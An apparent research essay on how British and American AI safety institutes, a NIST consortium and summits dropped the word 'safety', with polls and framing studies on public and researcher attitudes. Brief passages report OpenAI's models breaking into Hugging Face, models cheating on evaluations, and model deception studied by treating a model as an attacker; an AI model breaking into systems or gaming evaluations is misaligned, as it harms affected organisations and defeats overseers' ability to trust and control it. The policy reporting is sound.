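People who campaign for AI regulation may still prefer not to risk using the word "safety". The main groups on the "pro-safety" side include Public First, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, and Public First's Republican arm is called Defending Our Values. None of these names contains "safety". This could be ordinary marketing, since campaign groups often choose vague names, and the name Leading the Future doesn't mention innovation either. That explanation fits Guardrails Alliance less well, because "guardrails" already suggests safety.

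## Institutions that dropped the word safety, and what changed in their work

Britain and the United States each created an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and removed "safety" from its name in the first half of 2025. Both governments published a reason and a new remit, so readers can check how much the work changed too.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used the Munich Security Conference to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) gave the same reason ten days later in a letter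 to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

Kyle's department also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

These statements are consistent only if the institute had done little work on bias. As Fearnley and Habli noted, it had at least said that its work covered bias, so the announcement narrowed its official remit. It is harder to tell how much research this ended, because the department named no project or team that would close.

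Some journalists described a larger cut, including Meyer (2025), who wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute would also stop focusing on disinformation spread by AI. The announcement does not mention disinformation, and its closest reference is to "freedom of speech". But Meyer's reading is natural, because governments that study disinformation soon face questions about what people may say.

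The department also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The institute's new name has not limited its research on misaligned models, although few people would guess from the word "security" that it funds such work. In a written statement on 24 February (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle warned that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". Later that year the institute launched the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research that has grown to over £27 million.

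The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Its mission, according to its page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That wording uses neither "safety" nor "security" and could cover both.

### The US institute before its renaming

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that "safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation."

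Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. The institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit that month. On 19 February, reporters learned that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer thought the plan could be fatal to the institute because it targeted probationary employees. Probation usually lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were new.

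Axios reported that it was unclear whether officials had singled out the institute for its subject or chosen the people who were easiest to fire. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since officials were dismissing probationary workers across the federal government, and Axios expected the NIST cuts to affect more than half the staff of a semiconductor programme unrelated to AI safety.

The institute survived. The reports of a plan are good evidence that jobs there were under threat, but they don't establish how many people lost their jobs.

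### From safety to standards, and then to "Super Intelligence"

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

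Lutnick still put national security testing near the top of the centre's new remit. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also develop guidance on securing AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

Other tasks were about competition. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A safety institute might also have tested a Chinese model, but opposing foreign regulation is a different kind of work.

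The remit does not mention bias or misinformation. It doesn't mention misaligned models either, although the words "such as" leave some room for them. A researcher could argue that deception by today's models is a demonstrable risk, but would find it harder to argue this about a danger that only future models will pose. The remit refers to "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, which has looked like an oversight since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

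Later in 2025, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. According to Brookings, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This explicit instruction about content is more direct evidence of the narrowing in the United States than a change of name.

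The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an order Trump signed on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Existential safety researchers had been mocked for years for talking about superintelligence. The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

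### What the American centre still does

Some work begun under the old name continued. In February 2025, the month of the reported firing plan, the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership's first benchmark, a chemistry test produced 20 months after the announcement. By then, the government had renamed the institute twice.

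The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale says that earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem uses ambiguous ones to measure how much a model would help a novice and where its safeguards fail. Its designers keep the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

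Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

This is safety research in the broad sense. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so the project reflects official priorities as well as Scale's.

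The centre has also kept working with its British counterpart. NIST's list of the centre's output includes a joint test of a model before release, from when both bodies had "safety" in their names, and another joint exercise from after both had dropped the word. The list also includes practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI systems, and the centre's research blog discusses models that cheat on evaluations. Both subjects are close to what alignment researchers study, although the centre does not call them alignment.

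#### A small budget and no permanent director

The centre has nonetheless struggled to keep a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since.

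Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved too, and that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there will soften or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

The Associated Press also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. If the AP means all of the centre's research, the claim is too broad, because NIST's list includes a notice about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 2027.

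But nearly all the models the list names are Chinese, made by DeepSeek or Z.ai. If the centre is still testing American companies' new models, the public is learning little about the results. That is a loss compared with 2024, when the institute publicly explained its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year, although Britain has far fewer leading AI companies to test.

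Some Republicans want to spend more. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure. The American budget would be about a quarter of the British one at $20 million and somewhat larger than the British one at $100 million.

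The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In February 2025, Obernolte planned to reintroduce an earlier bill to call the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

### The consortium

Alongside its institute, the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, to advise on measuring AI safety. It began with about 200 members and had grown to about 280 by the time NIST renamed it in May 2026. Dozens of organisations were therefore willing to join a group with "safety" in its name, though many probably cared more about influencing government standards than about what the group was called.

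The Trump administration changed the consortium's language long before it changed the name. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it was seeking in a new agreement for members. The following month, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's order to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

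Officials also removed "responsible AI", the name Andrew Ng prefers to "AI safety". If they had objected only to the word "safety", they would have had no reason to delete it. They were removing a group of subjects that all three phrases suggested.

On 29 May 2026 the group became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected broader goals, including innovation, adoption and the use of American AI. NIST (2026) expected the group's activities to resume "in earnest" that August, which implies that little had been happening. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had never published records of the group's meetings or accomplishments. Without those records, it is impossible to say how much work the renaming interrupted.

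Although the consortium has dropped the word "safety", some of its six new task groups cover subjects associated with it. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, another will help NIST assess the risks and effects of AI, and a third is called the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group (BENGAL).

BENGAL will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. The group's description still covers bias, but as a defect that might mislead an analyst. It does not include questions such as whether a model treats Black loan applicants unfairly.

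### Summits and the international network

Organizers dropped "safety" from the name of the international AI summits after the first one, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea called the next one, in May 2024, the AI Seoul Summit. The French government held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the Indian government held the AI Impact Summit a year later.

The summit titles are weaker evidence than they look, because each host chose its own. A government that wants investment or wider access to AI has a reason to advertise those goals even if it thinks well of safety. The Seoul title dropped "safety" before Trump was re-elected, so American pressure can't fully explain the change.

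The network through which the national institutes cooperate also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The original name no longer described the membership once the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names, so the network would have had a practical reason to change it even if nobody in the other countries disliked the word.

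### Name and substance compared

| Body | Change of name | Work removed or played down | Work added | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Bias and questions touching on free speech | Criminal misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned models |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute to CAISI, June 2025 | Bias and misinformation; public reports on American models | Comparison with foreign AI; opposition to foreign regulation | Cyber, biological and chemical testing |
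| American centre | CAISI to CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Nothing in the published remit | Nothing in the published remit | The same six tasks |
| American consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium to NIST AI Consortium, May 2026 | Fairness as a skill sought from members | Adoption and promotion of American AI | Chemical and biological security |

British and American officials both narrowed their institutions' work on social issues and kept the testing for weapons and cyberattack risks. They differed most over misalignment. The British government kept it as an explicit concern and paid outside researchers to study it. American officials left it off their list of priorities, although some of the American centre's work touches on it.

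### Did the new names protect the work?

People who care about AI safety have read the American renaming in opposite ways. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In this view, the testing had bipartisan support, and a less contentious name let the Trump administration keep it.

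Carvao (2025) argued that the change reflected a shift in national priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. A former Commerce Department official had told Axios in February 2025, before the institute was renamed, that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm at first. But the official said the government would suffer later if it lost sight of what the most powerful models could do.

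MacKenzie is right that weapons testing continued with some of the same partners, but that doesn't prove the new name protected it. The name protected the work only if someone with the power to end it would have let it continue only without the word "safety". The planned firings make that plausible, but nobody has shown that officials spared the institute because they expected to rename it.

Dropping the word "safety" did not bring the centre money or stability, which also suggests that the word was not the main obstacle. More than a year after the change, the centre had a budget of $10 million, had lost two directors within months and was publishing little about American models. It might have fared even worse under its old name, but these problems have other causes that no name would fix.

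Carvao's account fits the published remit better, at least on social harms and international competition. It fits national security testing less well, because the government continued and extended that work. His contrast between long-term risk and innovation also leaves out an important part of the change. The bias research officials cut was mostly about present harms, and the biological testing they kept is partly about catastrophes that have not happened.

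#### Why the American case cannot isolate the name

The United States renamed its AI safety institute within five months of a new president taking office. Any differences between the institute's work in 2024 and the centre's work in 2026 could come from either change, though the new president probably accounts for most of them. Measuring the effect of the name alone would require comparing two administrations with the same aims, only one of which kept the word "safety".

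The months from January to June 2025 come closest to showing whether the name itself mattered, because Trump's officials were then in charge of a body still called the AI Safety Institute. Before the name changed, its staff had already missed the Paris summit, faced dismissal and seen the consortium's agreement rewritten. The administration's priorities changed first, so the new name looks more like a result than a cause. This order of events doesn't rule out the possibility that the word "safety" contributed by making the institute an easier target.

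Like Trump, some lawmakers wanted to rename the institute, and Axios reported that they had backed bipartisan legislation to do so. A Democratic president might eventually have signed such a law too. The testing programme could then have kept its work on bias under a new name, which would have made it possible to distinguish the change of name from the change in work.

The switch to "Super Intelligence" happened under the same administration and left the remit unchanged, which shows that a renaming can be purely cosmetic. We can't learn much from it about "safety", because the name had already lost that word and nobody was trying to escape a stigma attached to "AI".

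Britain is a better comparison because its government did not change. Labour had been in power for seven months when it renamed the institute, and the same minister, Kyle, oversaw it before and after. But he announced the new name, the exclusion of bias from the institute's work and the new criminal misuse team in one speech, so the British case can't isolate the effect of the name either. It does show that a government can drop "safety" and go on to spend more on alignment.

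### The case for "security"

"Security" is the more accurate word for much of what these institutes do. A tester who checks whether a model would help somebody make a nerve agent is worried about malicious people, and most of us would call protecting the public from them security. Hogarth could reasonably say that the new name described work his staff were already doing.

The word "security" also carries more weight with the people who control government money. A defence minister may see image diversity and chatbot politeness as someone else's problem, but can hardly say that about cyberattacks. The unanimous vote for a Center for AI Security and Innovation shows that Republicans and Democrats can both support the name, though they might also have accepted "safety", since they were voting on a whole bill and liked most of what was in it.

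Having "security" in its name also has a practical advantage for an institute, because it makes the institute look like a natural partner to intelligence and cyber defence agencies. Those agencies know how real attackers operate, and much of that knowledge is secret, so academic researchers who want to test whether a model could help such attackers need partners like Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. However, security professionals and safety researchers don't always think alike.

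"Security" is harder to confuse with content moderation than "safety" is. People annoyed by a chatbot's refusals are unlikely to blame a security institute. Kyle's promise to stay away from free speech reinforced the distinction. Given the timing, the promise may have been intended partly for an American audience, but this is a guess, since Kyle explained the change entirely in terms of British security and growth.

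### What "security" leaves out

Many safety problems, such as car crashes, biased hiring and dependence on chatbots, have no attacker, so "security" does not cover them. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* likewise treats misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society as safety issues but not security issues.

Other public bodies can take on these subjects. A road safety regulator is better qualified than an AI institute to investigate a car crash, and courts already deal with discrimination in hiring. The omission matters most where no other regulator has the responsibility or the technical skill, which may be the case for emotional dependence on chatbots.

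Deception by models is hard to classify. It counts as a security problem if researchers treat the model as a possible attacker, which is a sensible way to design a test. They can give a model access to a system, assume it will try to cause damage and see whether the defences hold. This approach can contain a misaligned model, but it doesn't explain how the model became misaligned or how to build a better one. Britain's AI Security Institute funds research on those questions through the Alignment Project, despite the institute's name. A later minister who wanted to save money could take the name literally and cut that funding.

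Calling the work "security" also changes who sees the results. In his February statement, Kyle promised to share the institute's research "with our allies", a smaller audience than everyone who uses AI. Engineers improve aircraft partly by publishing what went wrong, but security agencies are used to keeping weaknesses secret, often for good reason. For example, a public report on exactly how a model helped with a toxin could be dangerous.

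The word "security" also has opponents. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, responded to the British renaming by objecting to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the government turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that weaknesses in these systems could endanger national security. People with these concerns associate "security" with soldiers and surveillance. If an institute adopts the word to reassure one group of politicians, researchers who distrust the military may be less willing to work with it.

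## How the public hears the word

There is little sign that voters wanted officials to drop "safety" from these institutes' names. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

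Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. In the same survey, 79% of all adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views.

This is better evidence of attitudes to rules than to the phrase "AI safety". Gallup combined safety with data security, so someone whose bank details had leaked might choose the rules for that reason alone. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind, which suggests that the idea is easy to agree with in general terms.

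People give similar answers when the question doesn't mention safety. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026 and found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65%, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gallup's respondents were probably expressing the same wish for rules, so their answers show at most that the words "AI safety" did not put many of them off.

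The British public is at least as keen. In December 2025 the research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 UK adults for *UK Compass*. Of these, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI "safe and secure", and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. This question also combines safety with security. The report cites separate polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% put safety ahead of speed.

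In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults to pick the five principles that should matter most in AI research and development. Safety, presented on its own as a value, was among the favourites, along with transparency and accountability. The everyday word is popular even when applied to AI, though people who value safety may still dislike a movement or profession called "AI safety".

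### Safety and security by party

If Republicans have come to hear "safety" as a Democratic word, they should like a proposal less when it contains the word. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a rough test of this. The institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 about several kinds of oversight.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
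|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Government national-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| A formal review process before release | 64% | 66% |

Republicans supported safety testing as much as Democrats did. Both groups supported national-security testing less, but the drop was smaller among Republicans (7 points) than among Democrats (16 points). This is consistent with the word "security" changing who supports a proposal without making it more popular overall.

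However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the label, because the two proposals differ in more than one word, and some Republicans may have objected to the government running the tests. The poll included only about 339 Republicans, so gaps of a few points mean little. The institute also used volunteers from online panels, and it described the mandatory standards as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, which makes them hard to oppose.

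Another of its questions offered a choice between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI opportunity, similar to the contrast JD Vance drew in Paris between AI opportunity and AI safety. In response, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose opportunity.

The parties differ more when a question mentions China. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most did, and that Republicans were clearly less keen but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, Change Research had asked a similar question about American companies becoming less competitive globally, and majorities in every party preferred stricter rules.

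The question was about regulation, but Change Research put "AI Safety" in the headline. Gallup and the AI Policy Institute also used the phrase in their titles. The AI Policy Institute may have wanted to promote it, but the other two are general pollsters writing for a wide audience, and they evidently did not expect the phrase to sound like an insult.

All of these polls predate September 2026, when President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Some Republicans may answer differently now. But the polls do show that a year and a half of hostility from the White House, starting with Vance's speech, had not turned most Republican voters against AI safety rules.

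### How "AI safety" compares with other causes

The most direct evidence about the phrase "AI safety" comes from three pilot studies by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with charities and funders. It wanted to know whether people in effective altruism should present their work as effective altruism, as "longtermism", or as specific causes such as AI safety.

In the first pilot, about 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of unnamed causes and rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each one. For AI risk, about half saw a moderate description, "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The rest read about preventing threats from advanced AI that could lead to human extinction.

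People generally liked the more controversial descriptions less. The drop was large for factory farming and the welfare of possible digital minds, but pandemic and climate work were about equally popular with either description. Rethink Priorities put AI risk in neither group. The two AI descriptions differ in tone, content and whether they mention regulation, so any gap between them could have several causes.

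In a pilot, about 1,200 UK adults read the names and descriptions of seven ideas or causes, including "AI safety", and rated each on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction received the highest ratings. Effective altruism, effective giving and climate change action were rated slightly lower, and longtermism was rated far lower.

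| Item | Mean score out of 7 | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The last column is a measure called the probability of superiority. It is useful because a gap of 1.25 points on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret without knowing how widely people's answers vary. In its usual form, the measure for items A and B is:

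probability of superiority = P(A rated above B) + ½ × P(A and B rated equally)

The 78% figure means that you would expect about 78 out of 100 people to prefer AI safety to longtermism. At 50%, neither would have an advantage. Even longtermism scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people were closer to mild approval than to dislike.

#### What the bettors expected

Before publishing the results, Rethink Priorities let people bet on them with play money on Manifold, a prediction market. In *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, bettors put the chance that respondents would prefer effective giving at 72%. One bettor expected AI safety to do badly because its description didn't mention job security and sounded like "pumping more money into AI".

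Other bettors were also wrong to expect that pandemic preparedness would interest more people than AI safety did. Four of the six markets favoured the wrong answer. These errors are a reason not to rely on intuition about how the public will react to a name, including the intuition that "AI safety" has become toxic.

#### Why the score is not a score for the name

The UK respondents read the name and the description together. The description was the moderate one from the American pilot, and few people would object to making AI safe. A score of 6.00 could therefore reflect the description's popularity, even if people felt neutral about the name or slightly disliked it.

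Each person also rated all seven items, so the scores may partly reflect comparisons between them. AI safety might look better next to longtermism than it would alone. Rethink Priorities made this point when a reader asked how to interpret the differences, and said that estimating a name's effect would require showing each person only one item. It also warned that the pilots were too small to detect modest differences reliably.

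In the UK results, the description of global catastrophic risk reduction mentioned nuclear war, asteroids and technologies that "place civilization at risk", yet it scored almost the same as the milder description of AI safety. British respondents did not seem to mind hearing about enormous dangers, at least when AI was not singled out as the cause.

### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI have a harder task than pollsters who ask for an opinion, because a person can favour safety rules without giving them further thought. In Rethink Priorities' survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, 37% said they worried about AI "Only a little bit" and 19% not at all.

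Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talking about extinction makes this worse. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They advise talking about harms people already care about and using that concern to build support for policies that reduce all AI risks. They accept that extinction is a real danger but criticise how others present AI safety.

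They tested the advice on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw a given message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

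Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last with most groups. Even 18-to-24-year-olds, who liked it more than others did, ranked it fourth out of six themes.

The method ranks the 18 messages by how persuasive people find them relative to one another, but it doesn't show whether people find any of them persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't measure whether anyone did so. Their focus groups suggest that concern about an issue may not lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought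 it was up to them to retrain.

The wording of individual messages also affected the results. One message about mental health, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, scored so poorly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Each theme had only three messages, so a better set of extinction messages might have scored higher.

#### The effect of a real incident

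*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, suggests what the extinction messages lacked. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they find it more or less convincing. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

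In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like guesswork in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

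Engagious made other changes to the script too, acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The groups were also not a representative sample, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the result fits the view of Trippenbach and colleagues, who thought extinction messages failed because people had nothing in their experience to compare the danger with. By August 2026, there was a real event to describe.

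This makes their advice partly specific to the time they gave it. Extinction may still be a poor subject to open with, and Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and privacy, then moving to Hugging Face and finally to future catastrophes. It found that arguing for "safety guardrails" in this order worked with men and women of both ideologies, even though the American right had attacked both words.

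Participants in the first round also supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a way to turn AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. A campaigner who loses a conservative audience by asking for "AI regulation" could easily blame the word "safety" instead.

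#### One worry or two

The public shows no obvious sign of the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers. In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities asked about half the respondents to rate their agreement with several statements from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.4 for concern about biased algorithms and privacy and 1.2 for the statement that AI poses significant danger, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Agreement that AI development should accelerate averaged −0.3.

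Some respondents saw a version that put ethical problems ahead of more speculative harms. Agreement fell to 1.0, so people liked the ethical concerns better without the attack on the other camp. Many specialists find the broad meaning of "AI safety" unsatisfactory, but it may suit the public quite well. A parent can take it to mean protecting children, while someone who has read about Hugging Face can take it to mean controlling dangerous models.

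It also means the parent's support may not extend to existential safety. An organisation that works only on extinction risk is relying on answers to a different question if it tells a legislator that 80% of Americans support its work.

### An experiment on the name alone

Some campaigners already see the name as a problem. Safe to Say, a service that drafts messages for AI policy campaigners, advises them to avoid "AI safety" because it is becoming a partisan label. The service tests its advice on simulated audiences, which is weak evidence about real ones. It also recommends saying that every industry except AI meets "safety standards", so its advice seems to be against the phrase "AI safety" rather than the word "safety".

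Safe to Say supports its approach with a study of 60,000 people in which replacing "ban" with "standards" moved support by 9 to 20 points. But a ban and a standard are different policies, and an experiment on labels would have to keep the policy the same and change only its name.

Rethink Priorities came close to this in its remaining pilot, with about 2,100 US adults. One group rated names alone, another rated descriptions alone, and a third saw both. In the third group, some people saw a description labeled "existential risk reduction" and others saw the same description labeled "global catastrophic risk reduction." This is the right design, but the names did not include "AI safety." The results suggest that "security" is not always an improvement, since people who saw only the names rated "existential security" relatively poorly.

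Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares "safety", "security" and "responsible AI" as names for the same work, though other researchers have used parts of that design. *Appendix C* of an older American survey describes an experiment on whether people think AI, robots or both should be carefully managed. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments in which 7,867 US adults either read a randomly chosen message about bias in AI or went straight to the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave researchers two definitions of "AI safety research", varying the definition while keeping the name the same.

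It would not be difficult to run. Every respondent could read that a government office will test powerful AI models before release, to see whether they would help someone make a weapon or would evade their developers' control. At random, the text would call this "AI safety testing", "AI security testing", "responsible AI testing" or just "testing". Each person would see one version and say whether they supported it. The effect of the word "safety" would then be:

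label effect = support for "AI safety testing" − support for "testing"

To find out whether the word is partisan, researchers would calculate this separately for each party:

party difference = label effect among Republicans − label effect among Democrats

If 70% support the version with no special name, researchers would need about 1,400 people for each version, or about 5,500 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop. If the sample were split evenly between the two parties, the same number would be enough to detect a party difference of 10 points. Detecting a party difference of 5 points would take about four times as many.

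A second experiment could show people a job advertisement with the same duties and salary under each name, and ask whether they would apply or recommend the job to a friend. Some respondents should also see the names without a description, because most people who hear the phrase "AI safety" don't get an explanation with it. Their answers would show what people assume each kind of work involves.

Such an experiment might find that the word "safety" raises or lowers Republican support for a proposal by a few points. It is unlikely to find that the public as a whole hears the word as an insult. Most Republicans support safety rules and safety testing when pollsters use those words, and British adults gave "AI safety" one of the highest scores of any cause they rated.

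## How AI researchers regard safety work and its name

Most AI researchers, like most of the public, want more safety research. In four surveys since 2016 that used much the same question, the share of machine-learning researchers who want society to prioritize it more has risen from about half to 70%.

### Four surveys since 2016

Katja Grace and colleagues first asked in 2016 how much society should prioritise safety research, surveying people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 35% answered "more" and 12% "much more", a total of 47%.

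In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences a similar question, and 68% wanted more (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since repeated the question twice, in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Year of survey | Whom the researchers asked | What they said safety research was | Wanted it prioritised more |
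|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | Work mainly aimed at minimising the risks of AI | 47% |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | Work on making AI robust, trustworthy and obedient to its operator's intentions | 68% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | As in 2016 | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | As in 2016, with an extra example for some respondents | 70% |

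The 2016 definition excluded anything that researchers already achieve by making AI systems more capable, and one of its four examples was research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues dropped the exclusion, and none of their three examples mentioned extinction. Hardly anyone who builds AI wants it to be less robust or less trustworthy, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the new definition may explain some of the 21-point jump.

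But in 2022 AI Impacts used the 2016 wording again, surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and got almost the same result as Zhang and colleagues. A change of definition therefore can't explain the rise between 2016 and 2022. Nobody asked the 2016 question in 2019, so it is less clear when opinions changed.

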